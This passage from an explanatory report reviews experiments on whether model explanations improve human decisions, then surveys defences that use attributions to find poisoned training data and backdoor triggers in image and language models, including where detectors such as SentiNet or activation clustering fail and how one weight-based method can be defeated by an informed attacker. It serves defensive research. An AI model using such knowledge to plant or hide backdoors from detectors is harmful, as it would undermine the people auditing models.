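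The last two flats were unusual. One was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models priced it far too high because they added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The other was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its price best, and people who had seen a formula did worst.

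A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people given the hidden eight-feature one, although they didn't follow its predictions more closely. In the second, this difference in confidence was not significant.

The third experiment asked 1,000 people for an estimate before they saw the model and another afterwards. This allowed the researchers to calculate how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

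weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weights were about the same for the two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature model. But people who saw a formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had looked closely at each flat before the formula could distract them.

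The fourth experiment tested this idea by returning to the original design and showing some people a note that pointed out the unusual flats. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared, so the problem was probably attention. Consistent with this, the eight-feature formula, which put the most numbers on the screen, gave the worst results for ordinary flats in the first two experiments.

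These results weaken one argument for readable models. Rudin suggested that judges would immediately notice a missing factor if they could read the model, but participants who could see the formula were less likely to correct for what it left out. They were members of the public with a few minutes' practice, so an auditor with a week to study the formula might well do better. The third and fourth experiments suggest two easy precautions for a bank: asking loan officers for their own judgement before showing them the score, and flagging applicants who are unlike those in the training data.

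### Heatmaps that are partly wrong

Researchers who design explanation methods usually try to make them more faithful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations improve people's understanding in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026).

In one experiment, 200 participants saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on one short stretch of the line, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. Similar peaks and valleys appeared elsewhere, so people needed a heatmap to find the right stretch. They still had to work out for themselves which shape in that stretch led to which label. They had 20 practice trials, each followed by the AI's answer, and then 20 test trials without answers.

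The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct heatmap would show. They made heatmaps less accurate by sliding the highlighted area to one side until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. Each participant saw heatmaps at only one level of accuracy.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average share of labels predicted correctly | People who described the rule correctly |
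|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct did clearly worse than people with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% correct and fully correct heatmaps was inconclusive, because the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7.

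Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, partly because going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. But people with 70% heatmaps were already close to guessing, so that result may simply reflect how little further their accuracy could fall.

Even correct heatmaps helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many of the others did little better than chance. Some people seem to have misunderstood what the heatmap was for. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants across all four groups described only the highlighting, not the line underneath.

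Predicting the labels and describing the rule were also different skills. Of the 23 good predictors in the 100% group, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. In the 85% group, 9 of the 17 people who described the rule correctly predicted fewer than 16 labels. Some of this mismatch may arise because an abstract shape is hard to put into words.

People's ratings of their understanding were a poor measure of how well they could predict the AI. In the 100% group, whose heatmaps were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict it. Ratings were somewhat related to accuracy in the 100% group, but almost unrelated in the other groups.

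This experiment shows that even if a method got a perfect score for faithfulness, half of its users could still have to guess. Everyone in the experiment had a heatmap, so it couldn't test whether a partly wrong heatmap is worse than none.

### Reading too much into a chart

People can also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. They saw a model's score for a customer who wanted a higher credit-card limit and three explanations of the score, shown one at a time: a chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves.

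For each explanation, the researchers asked which features had mattered most, whether a particular feature had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if its value increased, and what the customer could change to reach a higher score. None of the three explanations was enough to answer all four questions. The interviewees generally read the charts correctly, but when a chart wasn't enough to answer a question, they rarely noticed, and they worked out an answer anyway.

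All nine took the shape or steepness of the ICE curves as a measure of importance. This is a mistake, because in the formula for pupils' grades every pupil's line is equally steep but their SHAP values differ. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. Four used SHAP values to decide whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the score, which the values can't show.

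Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes, even though the right answers were on the screen. People tended to keep using the chart they found most intuitive, and some took another chart as confirmation because it seemed to agree with them. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it didn't explain why people's first reading had been wrong.

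Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that does this. If someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature matters most, it explains that the curve can't show this and provides a chart that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. A third had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. Another third had a limited version of the chatbot, which said what the explanation couldn't show but didn't provide another. The rest had the full chatbot.

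Everyone then answered ten questions without the chatbot's help. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". This table shows how often people recognised that.

| Help received beforehand | SHAP chart | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains what the chart can't show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also provides a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

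Scores also rose on the four questions that could be answered from the explanation. For SHAP charts, they went from 67.6% with the note to 80.4% with the full chatbot. If the chatbot had only taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often, these scores would have fallen. Some of the improvement may have come from extra time, because people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10.

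The groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand. So a bank that asked its customers whether a chart was clear wouldn't find out that most of them were misreading it.

### Conversations and written summaries

A conversation may not help if it only explains the charts. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot based on a language model with a fixed page of questions and answers. The 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from an additive model, which displayed its curve for each feature. The researchers trained the model on less data so that it would make mistakes people could notice, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds.

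After practising on 16 cases, participants made predictions for new ones without the chatbot or the question page. They then answered questions about how the model behaved and where it was most likely to be wrong.

| Measure | Chatbot | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model) |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
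| Questions about its weak points answered correctly | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Both groups did better than the model, and no difference between the two groups was significant. The results are preliminary. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change them much, but with only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The study also can't show that the explanations helped people beat the model, because every participant saw the curves. Participants may instead have benefited from learning the true number of rentals after each practice case, or from already knowing that few people cycle in strong winds. The researchers plan a larger study that varies the curves, the assistance and the feedback separately.

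A language model can also turn SHAP values into a few sentences of plain English. Such summaries had scored highly for clarity and plausibility in earlier research. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested them on forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for human readers. The models' 2,730 judgements can help researchers choose what to test on people, but they aren't evidence of how people would respond.

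The summaries didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. For example, when the readers predicted whether a change to the inputs would raise or lower the forecast, they were right 57.9% of the time with a summary and 53.3% without one.

One experiment gave some readers a summary of a different week's forecast. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 with no summary, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Readers were about as confident with the wrong summary as with the right one, although both increases were small.

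The most worrying result came from a test with corrupted inputs. The researchers falsified the household's past electricity use, making it too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, and asked the readers whether each forecast was reliable. The readers caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without summaries, but only 15% with them. The summaries accurately reported the SHAP values for the false inputs, which seems to have made the forecasts look normal. With uncorrupted inputs, the readers correctly accepted 95.0% of the forecasts without summaries and 98.3% with them, so the summaries seem to have made readers more willing to call any forecast reliable.

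Researchers have found similar problems in studies of people. Lukassen and colleagues cite two papers from 2021. In Bansal and colleagues' paper, explanations made people accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving the joint decisions of people and AI. In Jesus and colleagues' paper, people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone.

### Where explanations have improved decisions

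Explanations made up of well-chosen examples can help non-experts notice a model's errors. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 English speakers to check a network that recognises handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The network had misread half of the 36 test images. Beside each image, participants saw three training images of the digit the network had predicted.

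For one group, the software chose the training images that the network treated as most similar to the test image. If the network mistakes a 6 for a 7, the most similar 7s will be odd ones that look like a 6, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. For the other group, the software used LIME and a global method based on Shapley values to find the parts of the image that mattered most for each digit. It then chose examples typical of the digit in those parts, so a misread image looked more out of place beside them.

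People who saw typical examples judged the network's answers correctly 70% of the time, compared with 65% in the other group, a difference of about two images out of 36. They rated the network's wrong answers as less correct than the other group did (2.49 out of 5, compared with 2.83), while the two groups rated its right answers almost the same. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per image instead of 15.7. A survey of opinions would not have shown the improvement, because the two groups didn't differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were with it.

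In this experiment, the software used importance scores to choose examples, which helped participants even though they never saw the scores. They only had to compare pictures. But the images were clean and centred, and real errors are rarely as common as one in two. Both groups also saw examples, so the result shows that good examples help more than ordinary ones, but it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no examples.

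It can be hard to tell why an explanation improved people's decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analyses a task in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Similar examples and LIME heatmaps of the important words both helped them, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random, which contain no information about the model. An improvement with LIME therefore doesn't by itself show that people learned anything from its scores. The benefit of explanations also differed greatly between this task and the other one analysed.

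Many people may not read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which so many participants missed an attention check hidden in the explanations that the researchers concluded the vast majority had not read every explanation in detail. People who made their first choice in under two seconds were right 65.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for people who took more than twenty seconds.

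### Doctors with and without explanations

Some of the best evidence that explanations help comes from skin-cancer diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) studied 76 dermatologists who diagnosed melanoma with an AI's help. In one phase they saw only its predictions, and in another they also saw explanations. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas a doctor detects and the share of harmless cases the doctor correctly rules out.

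Doctors' balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, or about six more correct diagnoses across 100 melanomas and 100 harmless cases. A difference this large would be unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.013), but practice could explain some of it because the same doctors took part in both phases.

The effect also varied a lot between dermatologists. With explanations, 34 became more accurate, 20 became less accurate and 22 stayed the same. A hospital that gave all its doctors explanations should expect some to become less accurate, and it would have to measure each doctor's results to find out which.

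Explanations made less difference in another study from 2025, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. Clinicians tried to identify from photographs of faces which of five genetic conditions, if any, each person had. They diagnosed each person first alone and then with help from an AI. One group saw only the AI's predictions and their probabilities. The other group also saw saliency maps and a score for each region of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had limited effect on their overall diagnostic performance.

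An explanation is most useful when the doctor is wrong, though one that matches the doctor's opinion can be reassuring. Interviews with heart specialists in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* show how easily people like an explanation for confirming what they already believe. The specialists strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. One was pleased that the most important feature was the blood marker they would have guessed. Another admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was, though most found the charts intuitive after a brief explanation.

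Some papers treat approval of this kind as evidence that an explanation works. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP values for normal and abnormal heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the model, and nine said they would be comfortable using it as an aid to diagnosis. The paper calls the survey a strong validation of its approach but acknowledges that it isn't a clinical validation. Greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, and the survey didn't test whether the cardiologists would trust a wrong prediction less than a right one.

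### Who uses explanations at work

In companies, the people who use explanations are mostly the engineers who build the models. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 of them were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used or studied them. Feature importance was by far the most common kind of explanation, usually as Shapley values. Engineers mainly used it to check a model before deploying it. Some loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators also received explanations, but the people affected by a model's decisions rarely did.

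The interviewees gave several reasons for this. Explanations often conflicted with what subject experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a misleading pattern. Some organisations therefore had an expert check each explanation before a user saw it. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited. Some explanations could also reveal private information from the training data.

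Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. This is risky, because a faithful explanation of a flawed model ought to surprise an expert. A bank that rejects every explanation that looks wrong to its loan officers may discard evidence that its models are flawed and keep using them.

Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice, so they probably took more interest in explanations than others do. The interviews are also several years old, but a newer survey suggests that some of the same habits remain. Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques for it. More had chosen a method because it was easy to use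 or well documented (53%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%).

They varied widely in how they checked explanations. About 44% compared them with expert knowledge, and 12% ran user studies. Almost a quarter either didn't check faithfulness or assumed it.

Even so, 44% said explanations had helped their projects significantly, and another 32% said moderately. But these are their own opinions, and 44% of the group said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Technical training doesn't prevent misreading either. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools.

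## Using explanations to find poisoned data and backdoors

The security team uses explanations to notice when something irrelevant is controlling the output. Unlike the applicant or the loan officer, they don't need to follow how the model reached a particular score. Backdoors suit this approach in one respect, because a trigger has to outweigh everything else in the input, so an accurate attribution should give it most of the importance.

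Defenders can look for several signs of tampering, and each requires them to have certain things already.

| Sign | What the defender must have |
|---|---|
| One small region or word controls the output | The model, a suspicious input and some clean inputs |
| Some examples of a class form a separate group | The training data and access to the model's internals |
| Feature importance has changed | An earlier model or batch of data known to be clean |
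| The model itself has unusual properties | The weights, and for some methods a collection of other models known to be clean or backdoored |

A copyright tag, a recession or a careless labeller can produce some of the same signs as poisoned data or a backdoor, so defenders also need a way to rule out innocent causes.

### A patch that changes any image

Suppose a camera system reports a warning sign where the driver can see a stop sign. A heatmap shows which part of the image mattered most, but every image has such a part, so the heatmap alone does not reveal an attack. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a defence that also tests whether the same part would change the model's answer when added to other images.

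1. Classify the image, then cut it into segments and classify each one. Apart from the model's first answer, the two classes with the highest confidence are candidates for what the image really shows.
2. Make a Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's answer and keep the area where the heat is above 15% of the maximum.
3. Make heatmaps for the two candidate classes, and remove any parts of the area that they also highlight.
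4. Paste what remains onto 100 clean images, and count how often the model now gives the suspicious answer.
5. Paste the same shape, filled with random noise, onto the same images and record the model's average confidence.

The last step is needed because a large patch can change the answer just by covering the object. In that case, the noise should also make the model less confident. If the model stays confident with the noise but changes its answer for most images with the real patch, the patch's content must be causing the change. The software learns the normal range of both measurements from clean images, so the defender doesn't need an example of an attack.

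SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks on a face-recognition network whose weights an attacker had altered directly, and raised a false alarm for one of 400 clean images. A road-sign network was a better test for data poisoning because it had learned its backdoor from its training data. On this network, SentiNet caught 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) but also flagged 19 of 145 clean images (13%). Chou and colleagues think the heatmaps caused the weaker results, since this network's grid was only 12 cells wide and the highlighted areas included unrelated parts of the sign.

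A false-alarm rate of 13% is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one stop sign in 10,000 carries a trigger, the check will raise about 1,300 false alarms for each real attack, and it may still miss the attack. The check also took about 2.5 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

SentiNet depends on the heatmap highlighting the trigger. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) reports a later test in which SentiNet consistently failed because Grad-CAM didn't locate the trigger accurately. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes Februus, a related method that also relies on Grad-CAM but removes the suspicious region so that the system can still classify the rest of the image.

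### A word that decides the answer

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar defence for text, called AttDef. It needs access to the model's internals and a small set of clean, labelled texts.

1. A separate language model, ELECTRA, checks whether any word seems out of place. If none does, the text goes to the classifier as usual.
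2. If a word does seem out of place, the software runs the classifier and passes the score for its answer back through the network to the words. This gives each word an importance score.
3. The software treats every word above a certain score as a possible trigger. The defender sets this cut-off as low as possible without losing more than two percentage points of accuracy on the clean texts.
4. The software replaces those words with a blank marker and runs the same classifier again. The second answer is the one it uses.

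Li and colleagues compared AttDef with ONION, a defence that uses no attribution. ONION removes one word at a time and checks whether a separate language model scores the text as more natural without it. Without a defence, the average success rate of attacks was between 97% and 100%. This table shows how much each method reduced it.

| Texts | AttDef | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Short film-review sentences | 50.7 points | 44.9 points |
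| Tweets | 24.4 points | 63.5 points |
| News summaries | 66.9 points | 68.9 points |
| Full film reviews | 51.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Average | 48.3 points | 44.4 points |

AttDef's better average comes from the full film reviews, which are over 200 words long. Removing one word hardly affects how natural they seem, so ONION fails completely on them. Without these reviews, ONION's average reduction would be 59 points and AttDef's 47. AttDef did badly on tweets partly because each attack inserted three trigger words, so the importance was split among them. With only one trigger word, its reduction rose to 60.7 points, still below ONION's 69.0. On average, about half of attacks still succeeded against either defence.

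A defender who also has the training data can do better. The software can search it for words that often have high scores in texts with the same label, then blank out those words in every new text. This raised AttDef's average reduction to 80 points, with a loss of 2.9 points of accuracy on clean texts. Only 16% of the words it identified as triggers were triggers. The small loss of accuracy suggests that the classifier usually didn't need the words that were wrongly blanked out.

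*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) combines two signals for each word, its gradient and its attention. Attention measures how much a language model draws on one word when it processes another.

score of a word = (attention it receives − average attention) × (its gradient ÷ average gradient)

In a ten-word text, each word gives out one unit of attention, so the average received is also one unit. A word that receives five units and has four times the average gradient scores (5 − 1) × 4 = 16. A word that receives 1.2 units and has 1.5 times the average gradient scores 0.3. If the highest score in a text is above the normal range for clean texts, the software changes a letter or two of that word so that the model no longer recognises it. Das and colleagues report that this reduced the success of attacks on small text classifiers more than existing defences did.

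A word can also dominate an explanation for good reasons. In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the importance falls mainly on the word "brilliant", but shifts to the trigger word "entirely" when someone inserts it. A reader can see that "brilliant" is a sensible reason to call a review positive. If a word is less obvious, the defender can use SentiNet's idea and insert the word into many other texts. An ordinary positive word should change the model's answer for some of them, while a trigger should change it for nearly all.

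### Triggers as a test of attribution methods

Researchers who plant a backdoor know exactly what made the model give the attacker's answer, whereas nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary prediction. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used this knowledge to compare nine attribution methods for images. Each method ranked the pixels of an image containing a trigger. The researchers then replaced the top-ranked pixels with those from the clean original and checked whether the model returned to its original answer. They also measured how much of the trigger the top-ranked pixels covered.

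Methods based on gradients and integrated gradients generally located triggers better than Grad-CAM and similar methods, whose coarse maps can't pick out single pixels. Plain gradients worked better when their absolute values were used. Surprisingly, more visible triggers weren't easier to locate, and the amount of poisoned training data made little difference.

The benchmark didn't include SHAP or LIME, and it tests a special case in which a single cause overrides all others. A method that finds such a cause may still be bad at dividing credit for a loan decision among ten features that each matter a little.

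Wang and Jia also used known triggers to test EnsembleSHAP, their method for explaining a majority vote over random subsets of a text's words. They inserted a trigger word three times into each text and used several methods to pick the five most important words. On IMDB film reviews, EnsembleSHAP had a recall of 0.892, or about 2.7 of the three copies on average, compared with 0.491, or about 1.5 copies, for ordinary Shapley values. EnsembleSHAP's precision was 0.535, close to the maximum of 0.6 when only three of the five words can be triggers.

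Wang and Jia calculated the ordinary Shapley values in this comparison for the model that classifies each subset, not for the majority vote, because explaining the vote would have taken far too long. They also limited the calculation to 1,000 runs of the model. One random order of the words in a 230-word review uses about 230 runs, so the limit allows only about four orders, compared with about 50 for a 20-word sentence. On a dataset of short sentences, ordinary Shapley values had a recall of 0.904, not far below EnsembleSHAP's 0.975. Much of the difference on film reviews is therefore probably sampling error.

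EnsembleSHAP also guarantees that if an attacker changes the majority vote by altering only a few features, some of those features will appear near the top of the list, because changing the vote must have raised their importance. In one set of image tests, the method was guaranteed to list at least 84% of the altered patches on average when the attacker could alter up to five.

### A separate group within one class

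A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned examples before anyone uses the trigger. In the earlier handwritten-digit example, the model learned to classify images with a white square as 7. Suppose 1,000 training images have the label "7", and 100 of them are other digits with a white square. The model outputs 7 for all 1,000 but for two different reasons, so its internal activations should differ between the two groups.

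Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM introduced activation clustering in 2018 to find such groups.

1. Train the model on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Run every training image through the model and record the activations in its last hidden layer.
3. For one label at a time, compress the activations to about ten numbers per image, and divide the images into the two groups that are most compact.
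4. Decide whether one of the groups is poisoned.

The last step is the hardest, because the software always produces two groups, even for a clean class. A clean class tends to divide into groups of similar size, while poisoned examples usually form a much smaller group. A better check is to train a new model without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group. If it classifies the images as 3s and 5s, their original labels were wrong. If it still classifies them as 7s, they are probably unusual 7s, perhaps with a bar through the stem.

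Tran, Li and Madry took a different approach in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). Instead of dividing a class into groups, they find the direction in which its activations vary most and give each example a score:

score = (distance from the class average along that direction)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. If the defender thinks that at most 10% of the class is poisoned, the method removes 15% to leave a margin for error. For our 1,000 images, that means removing 150, including at least 50 real 7s. In experiments with small colour photographs, the method removed nearly all the poisoned images in most cases, and the backdoor largely stopped working after retraining.

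Suppose, for example, that the activations of real 7s have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned images lie 5 units away from them. If 10% of the images are poisoned, the variance along the line between the two groups is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 3.25. This is the largest variance in any direction, so the method picks the right one. The average score is then about 1.25 for real 7s and 21.25 for poisoned images.

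When only 1% of the images are poisoned, the variance along that line is about 1.25. If real 7s with and without a bar differ enough to give a variance of 2 in another direction, the method will use that direction instead, removing 7s written in the less common style and leaving most of the poisoned images. In a bank's data, the unusual but genuine examples might be applicants who recently moved to the country, and removing them would make the model worse for such applicants.

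Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heatmaps instead of activations in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). They studied a classifier trained on a popular set of photographs. For every picture of a horse, they calculated a heatmap, shrank it to a standard size and grouped it with similar ones. This produced four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other surroundings in another. In the other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, it relied on a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture.

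About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse. The tag worked just like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted it to deceive anyone. The test photographs carried the tag too, so the classifier's high accuracy hid the problem.

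Groups of heatmaps are easier to interpret than groups of activations, because a person can see what each group has in common. A person still has to review the groups, because the software can't distinguish a good reason to expect a horse, such as a rider, from a bad one, such as a copyright tag.

### A change in feature importance

A bank that retrains its model every month can compare the new model's average SHAP values with the old one's. Suppose the average for the applicant's employer code jumps from 0.02 to 0.15. Someone may have poisoned the new records, but it's also possible that the bank started lending to a different group of people or that a large employer closed. If employer code overlaps with another feature, retraining alone can move importance from one to the other, as it did with models 5A and 5B. A new release of the SHAP software can also change the values.

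The bank can narrow this down by running both models on both months' applications with the same software. If the old model's scores also change between the two months, the applicants are different. If the two models have different scores for the same applications, the difference comes from training. The bank can then retrain the old model several times on trusted data to see how much the scores vary by chance. A change larger than this variation means the new records altered what the model learned. The records could still reflect a real change in who repays, so someone has to inspect them.

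Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, tested this kind of comparison on simulated drones. The drones had to form teams to photograph points of interest, and a random forest learned to predict the best team from the drones' positions. The researchers then added false positions and poor team choices to the training data, and compared the poisoned model's SHAP values on 100 test cases with the clean model's.

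The difference was statistically significant when 30% or 40% of the data was poisoned (p = 0.0005 and 0.0007), but not at 20% (p = 0.26). The paper's summary puts the threshold lower, at 10%. At 40%, the model's accuracy had fallen from 91% to 63%, which anyone with clean test data would notice without SHAP.

The comparison also requires a model known to be clean, which a bank that has bought records from the same supplier for years may not have. Asadi and colleagues didn't compare two clean models, so their results don't show how much of the difference would appear after ordinary retraining. The method is even less suitable for finding backdoors, because a backdoored model can behave almost exactly like a clean one on records without the trigger, and its average importance scores may hardly change.

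### Checking a model that arrives without its data

A company that downloads a trained model often has neither the training data nor an earlier version. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to look for backdoors using only the model and a few clean images. For each class, the method finds the neurons that would contribute most to that answer, even when the image shows something else. It then increases the activity of these neurons a few at a time. As they become active, accuracy should fall more sharply in a backdoored model than in a clean one, because a small number of neurons carry the backdoored model's response to the trigger.

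A second network learns to tell the two patterns apart, which requires hundreds of models already known to be clean or backdoored. Sikka and colleagues compared the results with two detectors that don't use attribution. Neural Cleanse is designed to reconstruct the trigger, and Cassandra measures how easily small changes to images fool the model. The table shows the chance that each method gives a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

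| Models tested | Attribution | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Road signs, first set | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Road signs, second set | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Road signs, third set | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Attribution clearly outperformed Cassandra only on the second set. The later sets had more kinds of networks and triggers. On the second set, a version of the attribution method scored 0.95 when the trigger affected every class but only 0.55 when it affected one class.

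Several methods can now scan a whole language model for backdoors, and the most successful make little or no use of feature importance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that gets a model to reproduce fragments of training text it has memorised, looks for recurring phrases, and tests whether any of them changes the model's attention and output in a suspicious way. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

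In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), Khilar found triggers without running the model. A calculation on the weights ranked part of the trigger first out of the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models were small, and Khilar also found that an attacker who knows about the method can defeat it.

### Tracing a bad answer in a language model

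Other methods examine individual prompts or answers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares detectors that flag prompts containing a trigger. With a simple trigger that the model had learned well, all of them scored above 0.94 on the scale used in the table above. With a trigger that depended on the context, two detectors that look for unusual activations did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method, which doesn't depend on activation patterns, was nearly perfect. Activation clustering and the spectral method may also miss such triggers, because they too assume that a trigger produces distinct activations.

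A defender who has seen a bad answer can work backwards to its source. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces answers to the training examples that contributed most to them, instead of to words in the prompt. The researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 examples used to fine-tune three language models, and their method picked out the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods that compare examples by their gradients consistently did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A company could use this method to clean its data, but only after an attack has happened or a tester has found the trigger.

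### Removing a backdoor by pruning

Once a company suspects a backdoor, the safest repair is to remove the poisoned examples and retrain the model, but often the company doesn't have the data or can't afford the computing power. Pruning, which removes selected neurons from the trained model, takes fewer resources. Gu and colleagues noticed in their original study of backdoors that some neurons responded only when the trigger was present. These neurons do nothing useful on clean images, so removing them should not harm the model.

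Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg turned this into a repair method in *Fine-Pruning* (2018).

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activity of each neuron in one of the last layers.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls below an acceptable level.
3. Train the remaining network briefly on clean data.

In the best case, the attack's success rate fell to zero and accuracy on clean inputs fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that neither pruning nor retraining alone was enough against an attacker who expected it, so they combined the two. The defender needs clean data for every step, but doesn't need to know the trigger or even be certain that one exists.

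Later research has cast doubt on the assumption that backdoor neurons stay inactive on clean data. Sikka and colleagues found that neurons that respond to a trigger also respond to ordinary images of the class the attacker chose. A defence that removes the least active neurons first would reach these late, and removing them would harm the model's performance on clean data.

Language models seem to have the same problem. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a trigger makes the output switch to another language. Attention heads are small components of these models that carry information from one word to another. Of the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger, three to six, depending on the model, were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Removing those heads to stop the backdoor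 could therefore damage the model's ordinary use of languages.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a similar backdoor by splitting the model's internal activity into many separate signals. Some of these signals identified prompts with a trigger almost perfectly. But switching off those found in attention heads and in the layers between them usually didn't stop the output from changing language. Switching off certain signals in the main stream of information that connects the layers did stop it. An explanation can therefore show where a model detects a trigger without revealing anything a defender could usefully remove.

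Current methods for language models still prune, but rely more on retraining. Das and colleagues describe PURE, which removes attention heads whose behaviour hardly varies on clean texts, evens out the attention of the others, and then fine-tunes the model. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) retrains the suspicious heads instead of removing them. It reports that heads become unusually similar to each other when a trigger is present, and that correcting this greatly reduced the success of attacks while preserving performance on normal tasks.

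Researchers can measure these reductions because they planted the backdoors and know the triggers. A company that prunes a downloaded model can check that the model still works on clean data, but without the trigger the company can't directly test whether a backdoor remains.

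## Why explanations miss a trigger nobody suspects

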